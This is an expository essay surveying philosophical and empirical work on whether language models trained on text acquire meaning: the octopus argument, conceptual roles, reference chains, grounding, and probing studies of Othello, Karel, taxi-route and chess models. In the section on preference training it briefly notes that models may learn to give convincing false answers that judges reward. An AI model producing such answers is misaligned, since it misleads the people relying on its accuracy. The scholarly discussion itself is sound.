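Then A invents a catapult for coconuts, sends detailed instructions for building one and asks what B thinks of it. The octopus doesn't know what "rope" and "coconut" refer to, so it can't build the device. But it has noticed that these words turn up in the same contexts as "mango" and "nail", and that B often said "Cool idea, great job!" when A talked about ropes and nails, so it sends that reply. A may well be satisfied, but only because A assumes that whoever writes English means something by it, and works out a meaning for the reply.

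Finally, an angry bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and begs B to explain how to make them into a weapon. None of B's earlier replies fits this request. Bender and Koller say that if the bear had not eaten A first, A would now have discovered the octopus's deception.

### Being found out and failing to understand

The story contains a prediction about behavior, that a program trained only on text will sooner or later give itself away. It also contains a claim about meaning, that the octopus understood nothing even while A was fooled. Searle's Chinese room involves only the claim about meaning, since Searle assumed the answers were perfect.

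Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 A's plea for help with the bear, and it continued with "You're not going to get away with this!" Because GPT-2 continues text and wasn't trained to answer questions, they also put the plea into a story in which a survivalist is about to give advice. In one of the five continuations, the advice was to punch the bear, run to the store and, once the bear had gone, "give her all of the sticks". In another, it was to hold the sticks overhead, which would stop the victim's heart and remove all fear. When they replaced the survivalist with Crocodile Dundee, the advice was to hug the bear and die.

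Bender and Koller also had GPT-2 complete "Three plus five equals" five times. It answered seven, six, ten and five, and once gave no number. They wrote that the problem was beyond GPT-2 and, they would argue, beyond any pure language model. The same year, OpenAI reported that GPT-3, another text-only model, could add two-digit numbers after seeing some examples.

The catapult is no better as a test. *The Vector Grounding Problem* points out that current models often give plausible replies to questions such as how to build one. The paper therefore presents a harder version of the story, in which A might never notice the switch.

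Bender and Koller had expected the octopus to fail because people keep thinking of new things to say. To keep up, they argued, it would have to memorize infinitely many messages and suitable replies. But a program that generalizes doesn't need a stored reply for each message, and the results on new Winograd sentences show that text-only models generalize to some extent.

The later successes are harder to interpret as evidence about meaning. The octopus had read only what two people wrote to each other, and bears had probably never come up. A large model has been trained on survival guides, hunting stories and engineering textbooks, so a good answer about the bear may be little more than advice from people who have met bears. But Bender and Koller can't rely much on this difference, because they wrote that the quantity of text was irrelevant and that the octopus could listen for as long as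 it liked. The quantity and variety of text turned out to matter a great deal for behavior.

Most of the models that now answer such questions have also learned from human ratings, and many from images, so their answers are poor evidence of what a model can learn from text alone. GPT-3's arithmetic is better evidence, but arithmetic may be a special case. The meaning of "eight" depends largely on how it relates to other number words, and text is full of those relations, whereas the meaning of "coconut" depends less on relations between words.

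The bear example is also a bad test of meaning. Many people who know what "bear" and "stick" mean would have no idea how to make a weapon. Bender and Koller mention that the task also takes reasoning and creative thinking, so GPT-2 could have failed because it lacked those.

Bender and Koller could keep their view of meaning even if a program never failed. They discuss programs that learn to translate from separate collections of text in two languages, without any paired sentences. They write that if these programs became as accurate as ordinary translation programs, this would seem to contradict their conclusion, but that it might instead show that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. One could likewise say that a good answer about catapults doesn't require understanding. Their claim about meaning therefore depends on the steps of their argument, which philosophers and cognitive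 scientists have attacked.

### Meaning as a place among other concepts

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, think the octopus knows a good deal about coconuts. They object that Bender and Koller assume, without showing it, that a word gets its meaning from what it refers to. "Justice" is meaningful even though there is no object to point at, and people can reason about where a king of San Francisco would live even though there isn't one.

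Their main example is "postage stamp". Most stamps are small pieces of paper, but some today are just barcodes, and a country could issue stamps made of glass, or stamps bigger than a house for very large parcels. Nobody who knows the word has considered all these possibilities. The stamps share a role, which is that someone pays for a stamp and attaches it to a letter so that the letter gets delivered. When credit cards were introduced, everyone knew at once that they could buy stamps with them.

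This is conceptual role theory, according to which a concept's meaning lies in its relations to other concepts. Another example is the equation f = m·a, which relates force, mass and acceleration without defining any of them. Most people who learned the equation at school can't say what mass ultimately is, but their thoughts about mass are still meaningful.

If the theory is right, nobody can determine what a model's words mean from its training data, as Bender and Koller try to, without examining how the model's internal states relate to each other. A model that assigns a high probability to people sticking stamps on letters to have them delivered has acquired part of the concept of a stamp. Piantadosi and Hill think reference is another part, important for some words and optional for others. The octopus doesn't know what a coconut looks like, but people once didn't know that water was H₂O,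 and the word "water" still meant something to them.

Piantadosi and Hill also argue that data from only one side of a relation can reveal the relation. Scientists infer things they can't observe from the traces those things leave. For example, they can build a theory of gravity from measurements of the moon's movements, because gravity causes those movements. Text could likewise reveal the human concepts that produced it.

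Piantadosi and Hill cite a mathematical result on rebuilding a complicated system from a record of just one of its variables. For example, a pendulum's state at any moment consists of its position and speed. Suppose we record only the position, which varies as cos t in suitable units. The speed is then −sin t, which equals cos(t + π/2), the position a quarter of a cycle later. We can therefore recover the speed by pairing each position with a later one, even though we never recorded it. Piantadosi and Hill suggest that text could similarly be a partial record of thought from which a program can recover some of the rest.

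The pendulum example refutes the idea that one-sided data can never be enough. It doesn't show that English text is enough, because the recovery depends on the pendulum following a simple law. Piantadosi and Hill accept that experiments are needed to find out whether it is.

Another of their examples is AlphaFold, a neural network that predicts the shapes of proteins. Its predictions often leave room for a zinc ion in exactly the right place, though its training data included no zinc ions. But AlphaFold was trained on the positions of atoms in space, so it doesn't show that a network can infer hidden structure from words.

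Their complaint about reference applies to only part of Bender and Koller's argument. Bender and Koller define meaning by communicative intents, which can concern abstract or imaginary worlds, so their definition can cover "justice" and "the king of San Francisco". The complaint does apply to the octopus story, in which the octopus fails because it doesn't know what "rope" and "coconut" refer to.

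Bender and Koller anticipated a reply of this kind. They accept that a model could use text to learn which expressions are similar, and perhaps a deeper structure of relations among them. They call this a reflection of meaning, not meaning itself, because it has no link to anything outside language.

A tiny system of symbols shows what relations can leave open. Piantadosi and Hill say that a symbol means "and" if it combines with the symbols for true and false in the right way. Take an operation ∘ on two symbols, p and q:

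| | p | q |
|---|---|---|
| **p** | p ∘ p = p | p ∘ q = q |
| **q** | q ∘ p = q | q ∘ q = q |

If p stands for true and q for false, ∘ means "and", since the result is true only when both inputs are. But if p stands for false and q for true, the same table describes "or". The relations between the symbols are the same in both readings, so they can't determine which is right. A larger system allows fewer such double readings. People also assert what they believe far more often than what they don't, which gives a learner a clue to which symbol means "true". It is much harder to say whether the clues in ordinary text are enough to determine what "coconut" stands for.

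*The Vector Grounding Problem* takes a stricter view, and *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* takes a stricter one still. The first paper says that relations of this kind may be all there is to the meaning of logical words such as "and", but that for nearly everything else they only connect representations to more representations.

 That paper makes intentions a condition of meaning, denies that models can plausibly have the right ones, and rejects conceptual roles as a substitute.

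Piantadosi and Hill credit models with intentions of a sort, though these are very different from A's intention to get help with a bear. They think a model's words express an internal state that has some conceptual role, and that choosing those words probably involves implicit planning.

### Luke, Peano and the ants

Luke, a student, has read only one sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, and it wrongly credited him with Kurt Gödel's 1931 proof that arithmetic is incomplete. Luke texts a friend, "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete." Some ants happen to leave a trail in the sand that spells out the same words.

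The ants have said nothing, but Luke has said something false about Peano, so his word "Peano" must refer to Peano. Yet the one substantial thing Luke believes about Peano is true only of Gödel. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) conclude in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* that a speaker can refer to someone without having met them or knowing much about them.

Luke succeeds in referring to Peano because other people used the name before him, in a chain that goes back to Peano. This is an externalist view of reference, on which facts outside the speaker's head help determine what a word refers to. Mandelkern and Linzen take it from the philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam. Putnam also applied it to words other than names. Many people can't tell an elm from a beech, but if they point at an elm and say "That's a beech," they have said something false. Their word still refers to beeches, because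 they use it for whatever experts call a beech.

Putnam also imagined a Twin Earth where the liquid in the rivers looks and tastes like water but is a different chemical, XYZ. Before anyone on either planet knew chemistry, people on both would have made the same inferences about "water", but the word referred to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth. This is a problem for Piantadosi and Hill, who write that having the right relations between concepts lets a person determine the reference.

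Suppose a language model trains on the sentence that Luke read and produces the same false claim. If Luke didn't need experience of Peano to refer to him, the model doesn't either. Its training text consists of words that people have used to refer to things, and the words have that history whether or not the model has access to it. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that whether a model's words refer depends on whether the model belongs to a community of speakers, as Luke does and the ants do not. They don't claim to have proved that the words refer.

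Membership might require making the usual inferences, for instance that an elm is a tree. Mandelkern and Linzen see no obstacle here, since language models are best at connections between words.

Intentions are a bigger difficulty. Requiring speakers to intend to refer to whoever fits their beliefs would be too strict, since Luke would then be referring to Gödel. A weaker requirement is that speakers implicitly intend to use the word as others do. Small children have this intention, though they can't explain it, and ants don't. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether language models have it.

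Their last example is Izzy, an imaginary person who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber and knows the world only through text on a screen. Izzy learns to write messages such as "Get me out of here!" Most people would accept that his words refer to things outside, but they may accept it because he is a person who wants to get out. The example shows that a speaker can refer to the world without perceiving it, but not that something without wishes or intentions can do so.

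This reply does not refute Bender and Koller's argument, as Mandelkern and Linzen acknowledge in a footnote. Bender and Koller say that a model can't learn the relation between words and what they are about, while Mandelkern and Linzen say that the model's words may have that relation anyway. Both claims could be true, in which case a model could refer to Peano without having learned who or what Peano was.

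### Objections to the chain

In *Language Models and Externalism*, Ostertag (2025) denies that a word's history generally explains why it refers. The objection draws on work about contrastive explanations, which are explanations of why one thing happened instead of another. For example, the fact that Ann was driving and Bob was the passenger explains why Ann got the speeding ticket and Bob didn't, but not why anyone got one. Similarly, the history of "water" may explain why it refers to H₂O and not XYZ without explaining why it refers to anything. On this view, we can use the history of "Peano" to identify whom a model's word would refer to, if it refers at all.

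The philosopher Steffen Koch has tried to explain how language models could refer to things without having intentions of their own. Human speakers keep a name attached to its bearer by intending to use it as others do. Engineers build language models to use words as the training text does, and Koch thinks this design is enough to continue the chain of communication that links a name to its bearer. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* denies that models are connected to human chains of communication, but still holds that their outputs can be true or false. As its subtitle suggests, it argues for a derivative kind of reference based on the intentions behind a model's design.

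Baggio and Murphy (2024), in *On the referential capacity of language models*, respond as internalists, who explain meaning by what is in speakers' minds. They accept Mandelkern and Linzen's conclusion for a narrow class of expressions but warn against generalizing from it. "Peano" is an easy case because there was one man for the chain to lead back to. Chomsky, the best-known internalist, gave London as a harder case. Someone can say that London is so polluted that it should be torn down and rebuilt 100 miles away. The sentence treats London as air, as buildings and as something that would survive the loss of both. It is hard to find a single object that fits all this, so for an internalist, the way people think about cities connects the uses of "London".

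Externalists can answer that some things in the world, such as cities, are simply complicated. But the example shows that tracing a word back to its origin explains little about how people use it in a sentence.

Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, raises the related objection that a chain of use can explain why "Paris" in a model's output is connected with a city, but not how the model distinguishes Paris in France from Paris in Texas. Rhee thinks the model does this through relations it has learned from text. If so, the relations Piantadosi and Hill describe would contribute to reference, though its source would still be human practice.

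### States selected to track the world

Harnad asked how symbols could have meaning independent of anyone's interpretation. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière ask the same about the vectors inside a neural network. Harnad proposed connecting words to sensory records, but they consider this insufficient because it links one representation to another without explaining how either represents anything in the world.

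They borrow two conditions from philosophers who study how brain states represent things. The first is that the state carries information about something, as smoke carries information about fire. This isn't enough, because every effect carries information about its causes, and smoke can't misrepresent anything. The second condition is that evolution or learning selected the state because it carries that information. Some cells in the brain's visual area respond to edges, and evolution kept them because detecting edges is useful, so detecting edges is their function, as pumping blood is the heart's. When an optical illusion makes these cells fire with no edge present, they misrepresent what is there.

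Coelho Mollo and Millière think language models easily meet the first condition. People write about the world, so their writing carries information about it. Even word order can carry such information, as in "Veni, vidi, vici", where the verbs follow the order of events. Models are connected to the world only through human writers, but most people are connected to enriched uranium in the same way and can still think about it.

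The second condition requires training to favor internal states because of what they track in the world, not just because they help to predict words. Coelho Mollo and Millière consider training on human preferences the clearest case. Suppose judges compare pairs of answers and always choose the more accurate one. An algorithm then adjusts the model to make the chosen answers more probable and the rejected ones less so. This training preserves states that carry correct information about the world, because that information leads to the chosen answers. The model can still make mistakes, just as the edge-detecting cells can.

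The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod objected that such a minor stage of training could hardly make the difference between meaning and no meaning, since models are impressive without that stage.

Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that being impressive and being meaningful are separate matters. Some simple organisms have states that represent things, and a complicated system might produce impressive output without having such states.

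A more serious worry is that training may select states that track what judges believe, which matches the facts only where the judges are right. Judges choose the answers they believe to be accurate, so a convincing false answer gets the same reward as a true one.

This argument doesn't contradict Bender and Koller, because a model trained on human preferences learns from more than text, and they never denied that preference data could teach some meaning.

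### Whether predicting text is enough

Coelho Mollo and Millière's second argument, which they make more tentatively, does concern text alone. People can describe any situation in many ways. Suppose, for illustration, that there were 1,000 situations and 1,000 ways of describing each. A model that memorized every description would need a million entries, while one that represented the situations and the ways of describing them separately would need only about 2,000. Training to predict text rewards such compact solutions, so it may favor internal states that stand for situations. Saba also started from the fact that learning is a form of compression, but concluded that it could never lead to understanding.

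Their evidence comes from Othello, a board game in which players place discs and turn over their opponent's. Researchers trained a network, Othello-GPT, only to predict the next move in lists of moves, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. Inside the network, they found patterns that recorded whether each square was empty, held one of the current player's discs or held an opponent's. When they altered the pattern for one square to change an opponent's disc into the current player's, the network's predictions changed to moves that would be legal on the altered board. The network was therefore using these patterns to predict moves.

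This is good evidence that training on sequences of symbols can produce a representation of something the sequences never describe, which goes directly against the premise that one-sided data are never enough. But in Othello the moves determine the board, so anyone who knows the rules can work out the position from the list of moves. The game is also the same whether the players use wooden discs or just call out the squares. Text about the weather does not determine whether it is raining. Coelho Mollo and Millière acknowledge that games are special, and expect text prediction to ground a model's states only in limited areas.

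*The Vector Grounding Problem* also concludes that giving the octopus eyes might not help, which goes against most intuitions about it. CLIP is trained to match photographs with their captions, but this training rewards only correct matches, so the paper doubts that CLIP's states have the function of representing the things in the photographs. In a 2026 blog post about the paper, the same authors are more hopeful about recent robots whose training connects what they perceive with what they do and whether it works.

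A reader of that post, Wojciech Kryszak, asked how a language model then differs from a simple automatic controller. Engineers also tune a controller's internal states so that they guide successful behavior, and few people would say that a controller means anything. Coelho Mollo and Millière can accept the comparison without giving up much, because they don't claim that a model with grounded states understands language or has a mind. But their claim is limited enough that someone could accept all of it and still think that the octopus did not understand what A was saying.

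### What each side means by meaning

A thought experiment by Coelho Mollo and Millière shows that the three replies are about different things. Engineers normally set a network's internal numbers at random before training. In the thought experiment, these random numbers happen to exactly match those of a fully trained model, so the two models would give the same answers to every question. Coelho Mollo and Millière say that the untrained model represents nothing, because no process selected its states for anything. Mandelkern and Linzen's view also counts against the untrained model, since no text connects its word "Peano" to earlier uses of the name. But the relations between its internal states are the same as in the trained model, so on Piantadosi and Hill's view it should have the same meanings.

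For Bender and Koller, understanding an expression means working out what someone wanted to communicate with it. A model could have well-organized concepts, words that refer to things, and internal states that track the world, and still fail to do this.

*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) divides knowing what words mean into two abilities. Inferential ability includes defining words, paraphrasing and drawing conclusions, while referential ability includes recognizing a chair as a chair and fetching a hammer when asked. The paper credits language models with much of the first and calls the second more controversial. Bender and Koller would not deny that models produce good paraphrases, and Piantadosi and Hill agree that the octopus couldn't pick out a coconut, so much of the dispute isn't about facts.

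Bender and Koller disagree with Piantadosi and Hill about how much a program can work out from text about the people who wrote it and the world they were writing about, and they would still disagree if everyone stopped using the word "meaning". Bender and Koller say that reconstructing speakers' intents from text is hopeless without some way of testing guesses about them. Piantadosi and Hill think that text preserves enough of the writers' concepts for a program to recover some of them.

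## Learning what programs do from their text

It is easier to test how much a learner can work out from text with programming languages than with English, because people agree on what a program means. Bender and Koller define the meaning of a Java program as the function from its inputs to its outputs. They imagine training a language model on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, a website where programmers publish their work. The model gets no compiler (software that turns code into something a computer can run) and no examples of programs' inputs and outputs. Someone then gives it a program and asks for the output.

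Bender and Koller consider asking a language model trained only on Java code to execute a program as unfair as asking it about dogs in unlabelled photographs. In their view, a system that has never observed programs' inputs and outputs can't learn how to execute Java code from its form.

### Tests inside the code

Real code often does contain inputs and outputs. Programmers write unit tests, short pieces of code that check whether other code works. In Python, a very simple one might be:

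```
x = 3; assert x == 3
```

The word "assert" makes a program stop with an error if the statement after it is false. Programmers expect their tests to pass, so a learner that reads many such lines could work out that "x = 3" gives x the value 3. Bender and Koller accept that a learner could pick up the meaning of Java this way. But they say a human developer would have to equip the learner to recognize and interpret the tests, and it would then have partial grounding as well as form.

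This boundary is hard to draw for code. A test is ordinary text in the same files as the rest of the program, but it also specifies part of the relation that Bender and Koller call meaning. A program's output, unlike a coconut, can appear in text because it is usually already a string of characters.

### When every expression has one value

In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) asked whether assertions provide enough information to learn what a language means. Their imaginary learner gets far more help than a language model does. It can pick any two expressions and any context, ask whether the two have the same value there, and receive a true answer. It must then assign each expression a representation. The learner succeeds if a second program, which can't ask questions, can always tell from these representations whether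 two expressions have the same value in a given context. Merrill and colleagues call this emulation, because the representations only have to preserve which expressions have the same value.

They prove that a learner can do this if every expression has the same value in every context where it can occur. Sums of whole numbers are an example, since "2+6" is always 8. The procedure is simple:

1. List all possible strings of the language's characters in a fixed order, shortest first.
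2. To represent an expression, go down the list and ask of each string whether it equals the expression.
3. Stop at the first string that does, and use its position in the list as the representation.

For "2+6", the learner gets "no" for 0 to 7 and "yes" for 8. For "5+3" it also stops at 8, so the two sums get the same representation, while "2+5" gets a different one. The search always ends because the learner eventually reaches the expression itself if nothing else matches first. Because context makes no difference, two expressions with the same representation are equal everywhere.

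The learner finds out only which expressions are equal, not that a spider has 8 legs. Piantadosi and Hill consider this a good part of meaning, while Bender and Koller consider it only a reflection of meaning.

### The hidden number

Real programming languages don't meet this condition, since a variable such as x can have a different value in every program. Merrill and colleagues prove that the learner can then fail. They invent a family of languages that work like Python except for one extra symbol, M, which stands for a number m. Each language has its own m, which can be infinite, and the learner does not know which language it is learning. The programs look like this, with any whole number in place of the 5:

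```
def leq():
    return 5 < M
print(leq())
```

The learner has to work out in which programs leq() equals True. It asks about the program with 5 and hears that they are equal, so m must be greater than 5. It asks about 1,000, and they are equal again. If m is infinite, it will get the same answer however large a number it tries, but at some point it has to stop asking. Suppose 1,000 is the largest number it has tried:

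| Line in the program | Value if m is 1,001 | Value if m is infinite |
|---|---|---|
| 5 < M | True | True |
| 1,000 < M | True | True |
| 1,001 < M | False | True |

All the answers so far fit both languages, so the learner produces the same representations for both. The second program must therefore give the same verdict on the last line in both cases, and one of the two verdicts will be wrong. Asking more questions doesn't help, because m could always be one more than the largest number tried.

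This result is weaker evidence against learning from text than it may seem. A learner who could run these programs would see the one with 1,000 print "True" whether m was 1,001 or infinite, so running it wouldn't help the learner distinguish the two cases. A finite amount of evidence can't settle infinitely many cases, and this limit applies to learners with grounding too.

Under the theorem, a learner also fails if it makes a single error in any context. If the programs contained only numbers up to a million, the learner could find what it needs to know about m by repeatedly halving the range, which takes about 20 questions. Merrill and colleagues mention this method in a footnote.

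They also say that they have proved nothing about natural languages. They suspect that English would, if anything, be harder to learn from assertions, because the meaning of a word like "that" can depend on the speakers' situation as well as on the other words.

### Working out what an equals sign means

A language model can't ask questions, and nobody tells it that "=" or "assert" has anything to do with equality. Wu, Merrill and colleagues (2022), in *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning*, tested whether ordinary models could learn from assertions anyway. They generated more than 800 million lines in a small logical language, such as:

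```
(T ∧ F) = (F ∨ F)
```

T and F stand for true and false, ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or" and ¬ for "not". The two sides of a line always have the same value, but neither side is ever just T or F, so no line directly states the value of an expression. The researchers trained a model the size of the smallest GPT-2 to predict these lines. They then trained a probe, a small classifier that takes the model's internal states as input, to tell whether two new expressions had the same value. It was right 98.8 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for a probe on an untrained network. They also tested the model without a probe, by having it complete new lines ending in, for example, "= (T ∧ _)". It gave the right value a higher probability than the wrong one 97 per cent of the time.

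Nobody had equipped this model to interpret assertions, but it did need carefully arranged text:

| Lines in the training text | Accuracy of the probe |
|---|---|
| a = b | 50.5% |
| a = b and b = a | 50.3% |
| a = b, a = a and b = b | 92.7% |
| all four | 98.8% |

Lines with the same expression on both sides of "=" are strong evidence that the symbol means equality. Programmers have little reason to write "assert x == x", so a model trained on real code would have to learn this meaning from other evidence.

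Wu and colleagues then made meaning depend on context by changing the rules so that (¬T) in one part of an expression turns every T in the neighboring part into F. This made learning harder for both models, but not impossible for the one like GPT-2. The probe's accuracy on that model fell to 79.9 per cent, and the model's own answers were right 91.1 per cent of the time. The model like RoBERTa, which learns by filling in gaps, dropped from 95.4 per cent to chance.

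English has a similar complication. "Lois Lane believes Superman is a hero" can be true while "Lois Lane believes Clark Kent is a hero" is false, although both names refer to the same man. But replacing "Lao" with "the official language of Laos" in "He speaks Lao" does not affect the truth of the sentence. Wu and colleagues trained probes on two early models, GPT-2 and BERT, to distinguish substitutions that preserve a sentence's truth from those that can change it. When each sentence contained both a verb like "believes" and a verb like "speaks", the probes did no better than chance. Both models are far weaker than today's, so this result is poor evidence about what current models represent.

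### A robot's unseen steps

*Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs* (Jin and Rinard, 2024) uses Karel, a language developed at Stanford in the 1970s for teaching programming. A Karel program steers a robot around a grid where some squares contain obstacles or markers. The paper's version has an eight-by-eight grid and five commands: move, turnLeft, turnRight, putMarker and pickMarker.

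The training text contained 500,000 randomly generated programs of six to ten commands. Before each program came five pairs of grids, written as symbols, that showed the world before and after the program ran. A model with 350 million parameters learned to predict this text. After training, when given five new pairs, it wrote a program that produced the right final grid in all five cases 92.4 per cent of the time. Three quarters of the way through training, only about 25 per cent of its programs were correct.

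The training text therefore included inputs and outputs, which the Java case rules out, but not the states in between. For the program "move, turnRight, move", the text gives the grid before the first command and after the last one, but not where the robot was after the first move. Jin and Rinard had the model write programs and trained probes on its internal states after each command to read the robot's position, its direction and whether it faced an obstacle. The simplest probe scored 63.2 per cent on the three combined, and the most powerful, a small neural network, scored 82.3 per cent.

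These scores could be misleading. A probe learns from the right answers, so it might have learned to carry out the commands itself, using model states that contain only a list of the commands so far. To check, the researchers changed what the commands do. They swapped left and right in one version and reassigned all five commands in another, so that turnRight, for example, moved the robot forward. They worked out where the robot would have been under the new rules and trained new probes to read this from the same internal states. If the states contained only a list of commands, the new probes should have done about as well as the old ones.

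| Probe | Real commands | Left and right swapped | All five reassigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2% | 57.3% | 53.1% |
| Small network | 79.1% | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| Larger network | 82.3% | 80.6% | 76.1% |

All the new probes did worse. With left and right swapped, the gap also widened in the second half of training, as the model got better at writing correct programs. The states therefore seem to contain some information about what the real commands do.

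It is harder to say how much they contain. Reassigning the commands makes four of the five turn the robot, instead of two, so its direction may simply be harder to track. Swapping left and right is a fairer comparison, because the new path is usually a mirror image of the old one, but the most powerful probe lost only 1.7 points in that test. The loss may be small because the probe did most of the computation itself in both cases, or because the model recorded the real path, which a powerful probe could easily convert to its mirror image.

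Jin and Rinard conclude that a model trained only to predict text can learn aspects of what programs do. They also dispute the claim that a developer must equip the learner to interpret tests, since they did not equip their model to do so. Bender and Koller could still count the pairs of grids as partial grounding.

### Why a list of moves can be enough

If Jin and Rinard had removed the grids, the model could not have learned anything about what the commands do. They picked the commands at random, and the robot accepts any command at any time, so no command would have been a clue to the effect of another. In Othello, players can make a move only if the board allows it, so every move in a transcript is a clue to the state of the board. Java code is somewhere in between, because programmers write a line in response to what the earlier lines do, such as when they check that a number isn't zero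 before dividing by it.

In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained Othello-GPT, the network whose internal board Coelho Mollo and Millière cite as evidence, on 20 million random but legal games. Only 0.01 per cent of the moves it then proposed were illegal. An Othello game can begin with any of four moves. When the researchers removed every game that began with a particular one of these from the training text, the error rate was still only 0.02 per cent, so the network had not just memorized games. *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that this result makes it implausible that the network looks up stored replies, which is what Bender and Koller thought the octopus would have to do.

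Probes on Othello-GPT's best layer got 1.7 per cent of squares wrong, compared with about 26 per cent for an untrained network. The edits to single squares showed that the network uses its internal board. They cut the average number of wrong predictions per position from 2.68 to 0.12, measured against the legal moves on the altered board, and worked just as well for positions that can't arise in a real game. Jin and Rinard did not try such edits on their model's representation of the robot's position.

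When Li and colleagues used linear probes to read the board from the network, the probes got more than 20 per cent of squares wrong. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) explains why. The probes were trained to distinguish black discs from white ones, but the network records whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is. Linear probes trained to detect this work well. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that information is missing, because the network may hold it in a form the researchers did not test for.

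Other studies have repeated the Othello experiment with different networks. In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), even a single-layer network played legal moves about 95 per cent of the time. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) tests seven kinds of model, including LLaMA-2 and Mistral, with a method that doesn't rely on probes. Its results also support the view that such models learn the layout of the board.

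### Good directions from a bad map

A program can make legal moves at a high rate while ignoring the board. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until all are full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions, because columns are seldom full.

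They therefore propose two stricter tests. If two sequences of moves lead to the same position, a model should allow the same continuations after both. If the sequences lead to different positions, the model should allow different continuations, even if the difference appears only many moves later.

Vafa and colleagues applied these tests to transformers trained on directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. Each line of text contained a starting point, a destination and a list of turns. A model trained on the shortest routes found the shortest route between new pairs of points 97 per cent of the time, and a probe could read the current intersection from its states with 91 per cent accuracy. Yet it did badly on both tests. It also got lost when the researchers replaced some of its turns with other legal ones, as if the driver had met a detour. A model trained on random walks through the city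 coped much better:

| | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random walks |
|---|---|---|
| Same place, same continuations (score out of 1) | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Different places told apart (score out of 1) | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Valid routes without detours | 99% | 99% |
| Valid routes with 10% of turns replaced | 8% | 100% |

Even the random-walk model had not learned the real map. When the researchers drew a map from its directions, it contained streets with impossible orientations and others that would need flyovers. Occasional errors alone do not explain this, because when the researchers added errors at the same rate to correct directions, the resulting map was much closer to the real one.

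Training data had the same effect in Othello. The network trained on random games passed both tests, while one trained on championship games failed them. Experts avoid bad moves as well as illegal ones, so their games don't show which of the missing moves the rules forbid. Public code has a similar limitation, because people write programs for a purpose. But it is far more varied than the games of one tournament circuit, which may partly compensate.

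### New tasks and hostile opponents

Newton's laws explained the planets' orbits and much else besides. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a model that predicts orbits can also apply what it has learned to a new task. They trained a transformer on ten million simulated solar systems, and its predictions of the planets' positions were almost perfect. They then trained it further to predict the force between a planet and its sun, which by Newton's law is

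F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance and G is a constant. They used software to find the formula that best fitted the model's answers. On five samples of solar systems it found five different formulas, all of them nonsense. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)).

For comparison, the researchers trained another program that did recover Newton's law, but they gave it the masses and distances directly. The transformer was given only the orbits, and a planet's mass has almost no effect on its own orbit. This may explain the mistakes about mass, but not why three of the five formulas left out distance, which the model could have calculated from the positions.

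The same researchers used a few examples to train Othello networks to answer new yes-or-no questions about boards. A network that uses the board should give the same answer for two lists of moves that lead to the same position. The transformer scored 0.703 on this measure, no better than the 0.708 of one that had never seen a game of Othello. In another experiment, they trained networks to write out the whole board. The networks often got it wrong, but their mistakes left the set of legal moves unchanged.

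These results are compatible with the editing experiment, which measured only whether the network predicted the right legal moves. Li and colleagues' probes could identify the contents of nearly every square, so a network may contain this information without using it when it learns something new.

*Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2026) tested 24 chess models against a program that picks whichever of its own legal moves is most likely to make the model reply with an illegal one. None of the models always played legally. Those with the most training data normally played legal moves between 99.75 and 99.98 per cent of the time, but the program forced an illegal move in 97 per cent of games against a model trained on ten million random games. Against a model trained on 16 million games between people, it succeeded in just under 40 per cent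 of games, and in 86 per cent when the game began with 60 random moves.

One illegal move in a whole game counted as failure here. This is a severe standard, since the models play without seeing a board, and a person who knows the rules might also slip when playing blindfold. A more damaging finding is that many of the models suddenly became unreliable when a game went past 150 moves, the maximum length of the training games. The rules of chess are the same at move 151, so these models had evidently learned something that depends on the length of the game.

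Balogh and Jelasity also doubt that most of their models use an internal board. A program designed to disrupt a model's record of the board, as read by a probe, was much less effective at causing illegal moves. When a model trained on many games did make an illegal move, the move was usually also illegal on the board the probe had read, so the model had the right board but did not use it.

However, they read the board from the last layer, just before the network outputs its move. In Othello-GPT, editing the board worked best when it started at the fourth of eight layers. A chess model might use its board in the middle layers and no longer use it by the last one. To find out, researchers would have to edit the board in the middle layers and see whether the moves change.

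## How much of a speaker's meaning a text carries

Othello, chess and Java have fixed rules, which a learner can try to work out from moves or code. People who speak and write English follow looser habits. For example, Lenat's team and Saba both noticed that people leave out what the hearer already knows. This could help a program learn from text, because if people avoid saying what already follows from their earlier sentences, the gaps in what they write are evidence of which sentences follow from which. But a single sentence may not contain enough to show what the speaker meant. Researchers have turned both ideas into theorems and tested them on real language.

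### Entailment from what people avoid saying

One sentence entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is, as "I have two cats" entails "I have a cat". In *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested a proof that two of them had published with a colleague in 2022. According to the proof, someone who knew exactly how probable every text was could work out which sentences entail which, without knowing what any of them meant.

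After "I have two cats", a speaker is unlikely to add "I don't have a cat", which is a contradiction, or "I have a cat", which is redundant. "One is orange" is a natural continuation because it is consistent and new. The proof builds this into a model of speakers, following the philosopher Paul Grice's idea that cooperative people say as much as is useful and no more. A speaker with beliefs w who has just said x goes on to say y with a probability proportional to

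exp(i(y | x, w) − c(y)).

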